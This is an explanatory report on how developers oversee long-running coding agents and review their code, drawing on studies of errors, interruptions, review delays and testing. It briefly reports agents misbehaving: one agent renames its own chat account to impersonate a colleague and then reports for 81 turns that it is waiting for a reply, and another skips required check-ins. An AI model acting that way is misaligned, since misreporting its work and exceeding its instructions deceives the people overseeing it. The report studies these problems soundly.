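Errors also cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause many of them. If errors came in groups of ten, the same average error rate of 0.1% would leave about 90% of 1,000-step runs clean, but the rest would usually contain ten errors each, all consistent with one another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early mistake stays in the agent's working notes, files or plan and later steps build on it, so the result is consistent but wrong. Once the photo company's agent has decided that "inactive" means an old last_login date,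 it uses that definition in the job, the tests and the summary.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of two-thirds of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

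In one reported run, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their results don't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. A language model did the annotation, and most of the tasks were research questions, not programming. But they cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs with the same pattern of errors that occur early and show symptoms late. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. A long run therefore gives an agent more chances to correct itself, but also more time to build on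 a mistake it hasn't noticed.

### The cost of checking too often or too late

Every check takes a developer's time and attention, while a wrong assumption that nobody checks can waste all the work that follows it. Suppose a developer checks after every k steps, and each check finds any wrong assumption the agent has made. On average, the agent will have built on that assumption for half the interval, so the time it costs the developer is roughly

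time per step = (time per check / k) + (p × time to undo one step × k / 2)

If each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing a wrong assumption, a check takes five minutes, and each wasted step takes a minute to undo, the best interval between checks is 100 steps. Checks and repairs then take about 10 minutes per 100 steps, compared with about 50 minutes when checking every 10 steps and about 20 minutes when checking every 400.

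The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the agent's reliability. If the agent made a quarter as many wrong assumptions, the developer should check half as often.

The calculation assumes that checks work and that people can undo the damage. Neither is certain. For example, a later check would not restore accounts that a test run had deleted from the live database. The calculation also spaces the checks evenly, but most of the errors that Wang and colleagues traced occurred early, so a check soon after the agent has chosen its approach is likely to save more work than one near the end. A check also has to lead to a new plan if the current one is wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to a saved state from before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, and that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

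### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Half of all runs lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest runs grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat as many new users arrived. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust and ambition, and improvements to the product, contributed to it.

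Experienced users relied less on manual approval than new users did, but interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of runs among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users still supervising, but in a different way. They watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Because people rarely refuse dangerous commands at a permission prompt, a developer who watches the whole run and stops it at the right moment could well supervise better than one who approves each step.

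The same figures could also reflect less oversight. More than 90% of experienced users' runs went uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those users were watching. Some interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Longer runs also give users more time to interrupt. If experienced users' runs were twice as long as new users', experienced users would be interrupting slightly less often per minute. New users who are asked to approve each action can also stop the agent by refusing one, so some of experienced users' extra interruptions may only replace refusals.

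The comparison is also between different people. Users who signed up after mid-September and reached 750 sessions by February were using Claude Code about five times a day, and they may have been more willing to let it work on its own from the start.

Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also takes this as a good sign. Fewer interventions can mean a better agent and more interruptions can mean a more attentive user, but either could also be a bad sign. To tell which, researchers would need to know what share of failing runs users stopped, and what share of good ones.

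Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to supervise hard tasks less than easy ones. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

### Newer measurements

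Researchers outside Anthropic have since measured Claude Code runs too.

| Source | Period | Median run | Length exceeded by one run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes, including idle time |
| Baumann and colleagues | To September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The figures come from different groups of users, so they don't form a trend. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from companies that use Jellyfish's software for tracking engineering teams. Its 94-minute figure includes time when the agent was only waiting, and one agent ran for over three hours while a server finished its automated checks. In 83% of the longest runs, people were active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary runs. But someone reading the agent's output without typing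 would probably count as inactive.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of runs and objected to the result of about 46%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. These developers therefore corrected the agent about ten times as often after a run as during it. They objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote some themselves, which suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention.

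The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann's data, the agent asked in only about 3% of runs, less often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. The users in Baumann's data are early adopters who chose to share their work, so neither rate necessarily holds for everyone.

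Many developers also divide their attention between several agents. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In June 2026, agents worked 2.5 hours a day for the median OpenAI employee and at least about 71 hours a day for the heaviest 1% of users at the company. The higher figure is equivalent to three agents running day and night, which is too much work for anyone to watch as it happens.

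### Who makes the decisions

A long run can follow a detailed instruction or a vague one, which matters for oversight. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of both the planning and execution decisions.

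People who knew the subject well also got more work from each prompt. A model rated users' expertise in the task at hand, whether or not they were programmers. A novice's prompt typically led to about five agent actions and an expert's to about 12. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce.

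Experts' sessions also went better. About 15% of novices' sessions achieved their goal with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate or higher expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. These comparisons control for the kind and value of the work, among other things. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

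If the pattern is real, some people can leave an agent alone for longer because they have already made the important decisions. A developer who tells the agent that "inactive" means no sign-ins, no uploads and no paid subscription for two years has less to watch for than one who just says "inactive".

### Limits, plans, watching and review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced agent users in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found four kinds of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work.

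Developers set limits in advance by writing standing instructions about the project, restricting which tools an agent may use, or listing things it must never delete. The photo company could put the live database on such a list. Some of the developers spent a lot of time on these settings, while others kept the defaults. Several felt they had little real control over the agent either way.

The developer and the agent then draft a plan together, question it and break the task into smaller pieces. The developer sometimes writes a key piece of code as an example. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely alone, because it made a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Developers found it hard to judge how much to spell out, because what is obvious to a person may not be obvious to an agent, and beyond some point explaining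 the task takes more effort than doing it.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched the agent live. Most never deliberately followed its reasoning, and those who looked mostly skimmed. The researchers think this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Stepping in did not always help, and another developer usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

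Developers discussed review after the run more than any other kind of oversight. To save time, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed for anything odd, and deferred to the agent on subjects they did not know. Relying on the plan becomes riskier as runs get longer, because the agent has more opportunities to depart from it. A developer who read only the plan in the Alex Turner case would probably not have learned about the renamed account.

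Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study shows which kinds of oversight exist but not how common or effective each is. Its tasks were small, so it provides little evidence about how people supervise an agent that runs for an hour.

### Professionals who kept runs short

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers at work for 45 minutes and surveyed another 99. Each of the 13 had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means accepting what the agent produces without looking closely at the code.

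The observed developers typically gave an agent about 1.8 steps per prompt, where a step is one instruction that may take the agent several actions. Two developers had plans of 70 or more steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

Nine of the 13 developers, all working in areas they knew, reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program but did not necessarily read the code. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra software. The last developer used the agent only for explanations and wrote the code himself.

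Both studies found that developers plan first and keep tasks small. At least four of Huang's 13 developers also followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, but Dhanorkar's interviewees said they seldom did. Huang's participants were thinking aloud while a researcher watched, so they may have paid more attention than usual.

None of the 99 survey respondents described agents as suitable for working entirely on their own, even though Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI projects, where enthusiasts are easiest to find. The study ran from August to October 2025, and in a 2026 revision they say that better tools may have reduced the need to review every line, though they still expect production software to need human supervision. Their nine careful reviewers show that professionals could supervise closely when runs were short. The study doesn't show whether professionals still do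 so when one agent works for an hour or three work at once.

### Overseeing code that nobody reads

At the other extreme, *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who had no formal software training and could not have reviewed the code at all. The operator used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and compared the answers with six months of project records.

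The operator described each feature and approved the approach before an agent wrote any code. The change then went through tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation. Next, the operator tried the feature on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to real patient data. They could propose lessons for later sessions, but these went into the project's rulebook only if the operator approved them.

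Ferris and Bonilla conclude that people exercised control at the points where an agent's work would have lasting effects, rather than by reading its code line by line. They compare this to the early history of compilers, when people stopped checking every machine instruction and turned to tests and proofs. They note that the comparison is imperfect because a coding agent has to guess what an unclear request means and may change its own tests.

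The arrangement worked best for things the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, and worst for things visible only through reports from other software. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising any alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so if 20 out of 100 checks stopped running and the other 80 passed, it would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long but legitimate job as failed and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

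Similarly, a manager at the photo company who can't read code could try signing in on a test copy of the site, but would have to rely on a report to know whether the job had removed deleted customers' pictures from the disk. The report would need to include a count of the files still on the disk, and to show clearly if the count had not run.

The case is the experience of one person, who designed both the platform and its checks. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or had fewer defects than it would have had otherwise. The stronger evidence is the failures, which the project's records document. After handing supervision to more agents, the operator still had to work out what each one had actually checked.

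### An agent that learns when to ask

A fixed rule for when an agent should stop will be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a coding agent that adjusts its autonomy to each developer. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. They also cite an experiment in which 81% of 48 participants preferred checks along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

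Hedwig first compares each proposed action with the developer's firm rules, such as never writing to the settings of the live system. The program enforces these rules whatever the model decides. If none applies, a small statistical model gives the action a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

The 13 values of x describe the action, for example how large the change is, how much of the program it could affect, whether it involves security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The weights, w, determine how much each value counts, and b is a constant. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary for later inspection, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer. Each approval or refusal adjusts the weights, so Hedwig gradually asks less about work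 the developer usually accepts. The developer can also withdraw permission to act without asking for one kind of change, without resetting the rest.

Hedwig stores the developer's corrections as short notes and gives the model the relevant ones at the start of later tasks. The model can also stop to ask a question.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes in total. They trained it on made-up decisions from a cautious developer and a permissive one. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to see first.

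| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 4 needed, 2 unnecessary | 2 needed, 0 unnecessary |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 unnecessary | 0 |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious developer cared about, while Claude Code made two changes without asking, although its instructions required it to ask first. For the permissive developer, Claude Code was better because it never interrupted. The comparison used one attempt per condition and no real users, so it is more a demonstration than a test, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge.

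According to the paper's explanation of its figures, the learned weights made Hedwig more inclined to approve riskier types of change after training on the cautious developer's refusals, and less inclined after training on the permissive developer's approvals. This is the opposite of the intended effect. Either the paper reports the sign the wrong way round or this part of the learning did not work, though the weight on earlier refusals did move in the intended direction.

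Hedwig also treats approval as evidence that an action was acceptable, which is a larger problem because developers who have stopped reading prompts approve almost everything. An agent that learned from them would ask for approval less and less often. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, but no one has tested whether this prevents the problem.

The score also might not flag the choice of last_login, which is a single line in a small new file. The model would have to raise that question itself, as it did in Hedwig's demonstration, where it found two ways to design a function and stopped to ask which one the developer wanted.

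## Reviewing finished changes, and keeping the understanding to do it

When the photo company's agent finishes, its work goes to one of the developer's colleagues as a pull request. That colleague may be the last person who can stop the account-deletion job before it reaches real customers.

Reviewers look for mistakes the author missed and judge whether the change fits the rest of the program. They also learn how the new code works, so at least two people can repair it. If the code starts deleting the wrong accounts while its author is on holiday, the reviewer knows where to look.

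Reviewers also use what they know about the author. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) lists what a reviewer typically knows about a colleague, such as how senior they are, which parts of the program they know well and which parts they tend to rush. If a line looks odd, the reviewer can ask the colleague and get an answer in half a minute. A language model writes every line in the same confident style, whether the line was routine or a guess, so the reviewer can't tell which parts need attention. Reading every line with equal care would be safest, but is hard to do when an agent can produce thousands of lines at a time.

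JetBrains and Lund University developed this argument through design sessions with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43. The argument somewhat overstates the loss, because the reviewer can still question the developer who instructed the agent. How much that helps depends on whether the developer understands the code.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

A modest increase in submitted changes can cause a large delay. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and reviewers handle them one at a time,

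average days from submission to approval = 1 / (changes the team can review per day − changes submitted per day)

A team that can review ten changes a day and receives eight approves a change half a day after submission, on average. If submissions rise by a fifth, to 9.6 a day, the average rises to two and a half days. Above ten a day, the backlog keeps growing.

The team can shorten the review queue by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, or by writing less code. It can also read each change less carefully or merge some without reading them, but both of these mean less checking.

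Generated code can also shift work from the author to the reviewer, because someone can now submit a change in less time than a maintainer needs to reject it. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have seen more low-quality, AI-driven submissions, which take up their core developers' time.

### Slower reviews at firms that adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a Harvard working paper, studies what happened to code review when firms adopted coding agents. Its data come from companies that use Jellyfish's tracking software. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, calendar meetings and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026.

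Firms that adopted agents may have changed over these years for other reasons. Chen and Stratton therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at firms that adopted agents with the change over the same period at firms that had not:

estimated effect = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

Suppose the average review time starts at 20 hours in both groups of firms, then rises to 30 hours at the firms with agents and 24 hours at the others. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute ten extra hours to agents. The difference-in-differences estimate is six hours, because reviews took four hours longer even at firms without agents. Firms adopted agents at different times, so late adopters can serve as a comparison for early ones.

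The method assumes that, without agents, both groups would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because firms vary widely in how long they take for legal approval, security checks and trials, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to hire many junior developers in the same months they bought agents. Reviewers would send back more code from the new staff, and the estimated effect of agents would include that increase.

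After adoption, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

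Together, these increases mean about 36% more reviews, if each request for changes leads to one more round of review. A firm that used to submit 100 pull requests, which needed 113 reviews, now submits 123, which need about 154. The share of workers who did any reviewing rose by only 14%.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) describes the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

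| Change after adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | +49% | +56%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +14%, borderline significant |

The results for review are similar in both versions, but the result for completed tasks changed more. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks, while in November their best estimate was slightly above 12%. Agents improved during the added months and the set of firms changed, and either could explain the difference. In both versions, completed tasks rose much less than code did.

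A study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, reported by IT Brew, found a similar gap. Agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers blame "human bottlenecks". Counting releases may understate how much more code is released, though, since a team can put more into each one.

### Why reviewers sent more code back

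Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair than people's, because reviewers asked for more changes even though pull requests did not become significantly larger.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated changes caused outages, their company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Only one person could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and that person had time about once a week. A difference-in-differences estimate can't separate the effect of worse code from that of stricter rules, because both came with the agents. Reviewers may also ask for more small improvements when they know an agent can make them in minutes.

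Woodruff reports that changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer and that the review then took 59% longer, which suggests that reviewers were harder to get hold of and slower once they started. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 23% less labour into coding and 43% more into review.

After reading the paper, the software blogger Woodruff withdrew a claim made two days earlier, that most teams overwhelmed by generated code end up approving it without a proper look. People at these firms seemed to be reading the code more closely, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly even though developers submitted much more code. Woodruff therefore sees the delay as a sign that review is working, because reviewers are catching the extra faults before they reach customers.

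That is a reasonable interpretation, but bug reports are weak evidence for it because they include only problems that somebody noticed. If the account-deletion job leaves deleted customers' photographs on the disk, no customer will notice. Woodruff also points out that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms which pay to analyse their engineering teams are probably more disciplined than most.

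### Faster reviews with and without agents

Awan (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, presented at the software engineering conference ESEM. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

Awan concludes that this change in reviewing probably reflects a wider trend in software development, because reviews by 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity changed in the same way. Awan had set out to test for complacency, the tendency to check less carefully once a machine seems reliable, and without this comparison the change would have looked like it.

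Developers in the repositories with agents also tested somewhat more, on all three of Awan's measures, and put about as much effort into coding as before. Their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Awan counts this as better documentation, but agents can write descriptions too, so the extra text may have taken developers no effort and given reviewers little information.

The general trend that Awan found is consistent with Chen and Stratton's results, because a difference-in-differences estimate removes any trend that both groups share. Three invented cases show how reviews could get faster overall even though agents slow them down.

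| Average review time | With agents | Without agents | Estimated effect of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower everywhere | 20 → 30 hours | 20 → 24 hours | +6 hours |
| Faster everywhere, equally | 20 → 15 hours | 20 → 15 hours | 0 |
| Faster everywhere, but less so with agents | 20 → 18 hours | 20 → 12 hours | +6 hours |

In the last case, reviewers who work with agents would correctly say that they review faster than they used to, but they would still be six hours slower than they would have been without agents.

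The two studies disagree about whether agents slow review. Chen and Stratton estimate a large slowdown, while Awan found no clear effect. The most likely explanation is the amount of code. Firms in the Harvard data submitted far more pull requests after adopting agents, while coding effort in Awan's repositories stayed stable. If reviewers receive no more code than before, they have no extra backlog. Awan's sample is also much smaller, so a moderate effect would be harder to detect.

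Awan's comparison group may also have used AI. A developer can run an agent on their own machine and submit the result under their own name, leaving no agent activity for a researcher to find. If AI tools changed how people review code everywhere, the comparison would subtract part of their effect as if it were a general trend. The study is good evidence that agents visibly working in a repository did not make its reviewers more careless than others, but weaker evidence that AI had nothing to do with the change.

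### Reviewers who understand the intent

Logs can show how long a review took, but not what the reviewer understood. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked about this in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 325 answered every question. CodeRabbit, which sells AI tools for code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results.

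Most respondents (82%) said developers at their organisation still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of this code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

Understanding the intent of the account-deletion job would not be enough to catch its bug. A reviewer can see that the job is meant to remove idle accounts, agree that the company needs this, and still approve code that treats an account with an empty sign-in date as idle for more than fifty years. The pull request would count towards both the 82% and the 58%.

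More of LeadDev's respondents reported slower reviews (38%) than faster ones (25%), and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. These answers fit the Harvard results better than Awan's. Two-thirds also said that pull requests had grown, but the August version of Chen and Stratton's Harvard paper found no significant change in their size. Respondents may remember large pull requests more easily, or pull requests may have grown at the organisations LeadDev reached but not at Jellyfish's customers.

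CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up with review, so the figures about bottlenecks deserve some caution. The answers about understanding are harder to dismiss, because few engineers gain anything by admitting that they don't fully understand what they approve. But those answers are self-reports, and the published figures don't show how many reviewers understood every detail of a colleague's code before agents existed.

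Few organisations could check whether their reviews work. 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that get past review into the released product, and 24% said theirs measures nothing about code review.

### What developers understand of code they did not write

Before agents, a reviewer was usually the second person to think through the code, because the author had done so while writing it. If the author of a pull request has only instructed an agent and skimmed the result, the reviewer may be the first. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how much authors lose by delegating like this.

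In one experiment, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe with a larger board, where each player places two symbols per turn. Half of the students worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

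The students, who had not been told to expect a test, then answered 12 questions about their own code. They could see only the snippets included in the questions. Some questions asked which functions or page elements the code contained. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or how the game would behave if that code were different.

The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions (p < 0.002). Among students with the chatbot, those who did better on a short web programming quiz at the start of the study also built better games. With the agent, nearly everyone built a good game whatever their skill, but skilled students still understood their code better. A reviewer or manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which students understood them.

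Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game, this time with only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better. Balepur and colleagues think two effects roughly cancelled out, because the agent had left these students with better code but a poorer understanding of it. Among students whose first games were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

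That comparison is less reliable than the main results. Balepur and colleagues assigned the tools at random, but the tool affected how accurate the first game was. A student who built an excellent game with only the chatbot was probably more able than one who did so with the agent, and a 12-question quiz can correct for only part of that difference in ability. The safest conclusion is that using the agent clearly reduced students' understanding, but that within 20 minutes this did not yet make them worse at extending their program.

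How students reviewed the agent's edits was related to how much they understood.

| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Score on questions about their code | Score on the opening quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
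| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Some students appear in more than one row, and those who reviewed file by file already knew more, so the table can't show that careful reviewing caused the better scores. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average of the students who had written the code themselves. Students also tended to understand more when the agent's code was shorter and had fewer comments, and when they had included technical detail in their prompts instead of pasting in the task description.

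The students knew they understood less with the agent, and most preferred it anyway. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely looked at the changes despite believing this would be "detrimental in the long run".

The participants were students earning course credit on a game that nobody would maintain, and a professional who expects to be held responsible for the code might read it more closely. The experiment also compared them with people who wrote their own code, but reviewers have always had to judge code they did not write. It is therefore better evidence of what authors lose than of what reviewers lose.

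### Losing the skill as well as the knowledge

Losing the general skill of reading code, or never acquiring it, would be more serious for review than forgetting one program, which a developer can read again. A 2026 trial at Anthropic by Shen and Tamkin studied learning a new programming library with AI help. Balepur and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI built to finish tasks can harm the learning of new skills. Shen told Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen their cognitive effort, not to avoid it.

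Both experiments measured people soon after they had used AI, so neither can show whether experienced reviewers get worse after several years of delegating. That would take a study that follows the same developers over time. The concern is more immediate for junior developers, who still have to learn what a careless date comparison looks like before they can spot one in a pull request.

Surveys suggest that working developers also lose track of their code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. Nearly all had accepted a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. A developer could agree after a single such experience, so the figure doesn't show how much of their code they fail to understand.

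The same researchers watched 14 developers build an application with their own tools and interviewed them afterwards. Developers understood code that they had written themselves or that followed their team's conventions. Seniority did not predict who understood the resulting code. If the finding about conventions holds more widely, a team could keep some of its understanding by making agents follow patterns its members already know. At the photo company, a reviewer who has seen ten nightly jobs with the same structure would notice an unusual step in the eleventh.

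The developers also said checking the code took up much of the time they had saved by generating it. When deciding whether to accept the model's output, some considered how much money another attempt would cost.

### Judging behaviour without knowing every line

A reviewer may not need to know every line. Someone reviewing the account-deletion job could ask whose accounts it would delete, what happens to their pictures and whether the company can restore an account. These questions could expose the misreading of "inactive" more reliably than reading the code closely, because code that accurately implements the wrong rule looks correct.

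They might not expose the empty sign-in date. To find that without reading the code, the reviewer could run the job on a copy of the database and look through the accounts it chose. An account opened the day before would stand out, if the copy was recent enough to include one. Judging behaviour can therefore catch a mistake in a single line, but only if the reviewer happens to see a case the mistake affects.

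The closest real test of this approach is a project that Ferris and Bonilla studied, in which an operator without software training released a healthcare platform built by agents. Instead of reading the code, the operator built up a large collection of checks. The researchers compared these with 84 concerns from recognised security and health-privacy guidance that the operator had not consulted, and found that the checks already covered 69 of them (82%). This shows that a person can think of most of the right questions without reading the code. The coverage figure doesn't measure whether the checks gave correct results, though, and several of the platform's monitors gave false reassurance about things the operator couldn't see, such as backups.

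Balepur's experiment also gives the approach some support, since students who understood their code poorly could still extend it. One student said the agent's comments showed where to add features, but that the rest of the code was much harder to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed it. Knowing roughly where things are may be enough to add a button to a game, but a reviewer of the deletion job would also need to know which other parts of the program use the accounts table.

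Reviewers often lack this broader knowledge too. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the system's design and how much damage it could do. Firms also seem to value familiarity with the code itself. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews in the Harvard data. If developers gain that familiarity mostly by writing code, delegating the writing will gradually leave fewer people able to review it, and a firm can't quickly hire more of them.

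Firms will be under pressure to speed up review regardless. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that a manager looking only at approval times could not tell whether they fell because reviewers got smaller changes and better tests or because the company approved more changes automatically.

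One compromise is to reserve close reading for the changes that could do the most harm. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules or the structure of a database should go to an engineer responsible for that area, whether a person or a model wrote them. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review. Developers who release risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip review until their record improves.

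This depends on recognising the risky changes, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. The deletion job is a short new file and one extra line in a schedule. It doesn't change payments, access rules or the database structure, so by Gill's list it could be released without anyone reading it.

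## Tests as grounds for trust

A passing test shows that the code produced the expected result for one particular input. It doesn't show what the code does with other inputs, or whether the expected result is correct. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed overlooked both limits by treating test results as guarantees.

### What 300 passes can support

Suppose the photo company has a million accounts and the deletion job would handle an unknown share of them, p, wrongly. If a tester picks n accounts at random and tries the job on each,

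chance that all n tests pass = (1 − p)^n

If the failure rate were 1%, 300 tests would all pass only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For n passing tests, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Random accounts tested, all passing | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Mistakes this still allows among a million accounts |
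|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Tests easily miss rare cases, and only a proof can cover every possible input. If one account in a thousand has an empty sign-in date, a random sample of 300 accounts has a 74% chance of including none of them.

The rule also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If the tester uses last year's copy of the database and the company has since started selling gift accounts, the 300 passes are no evidence that the code handles gift accounts correctly. The tests an agent writes are usually a few cases it thought of and probably handled in the code, rather than a random sample. If the agent keeps changing the code until the same 300 tests pass, it may have fixed only those cases, so the tester needs 300 new accounts.

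More testing doesn't help if the expected answers are wrong. If the agent's tests use last_login to decide the expected answer, as its code does, all million accounts could pass even if last_login is the wrong field. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on how often the code disagrees with the tests. This is also a limit on how often the code is wrong, but only if the tests are right.

### Testing rules, and testing the tests

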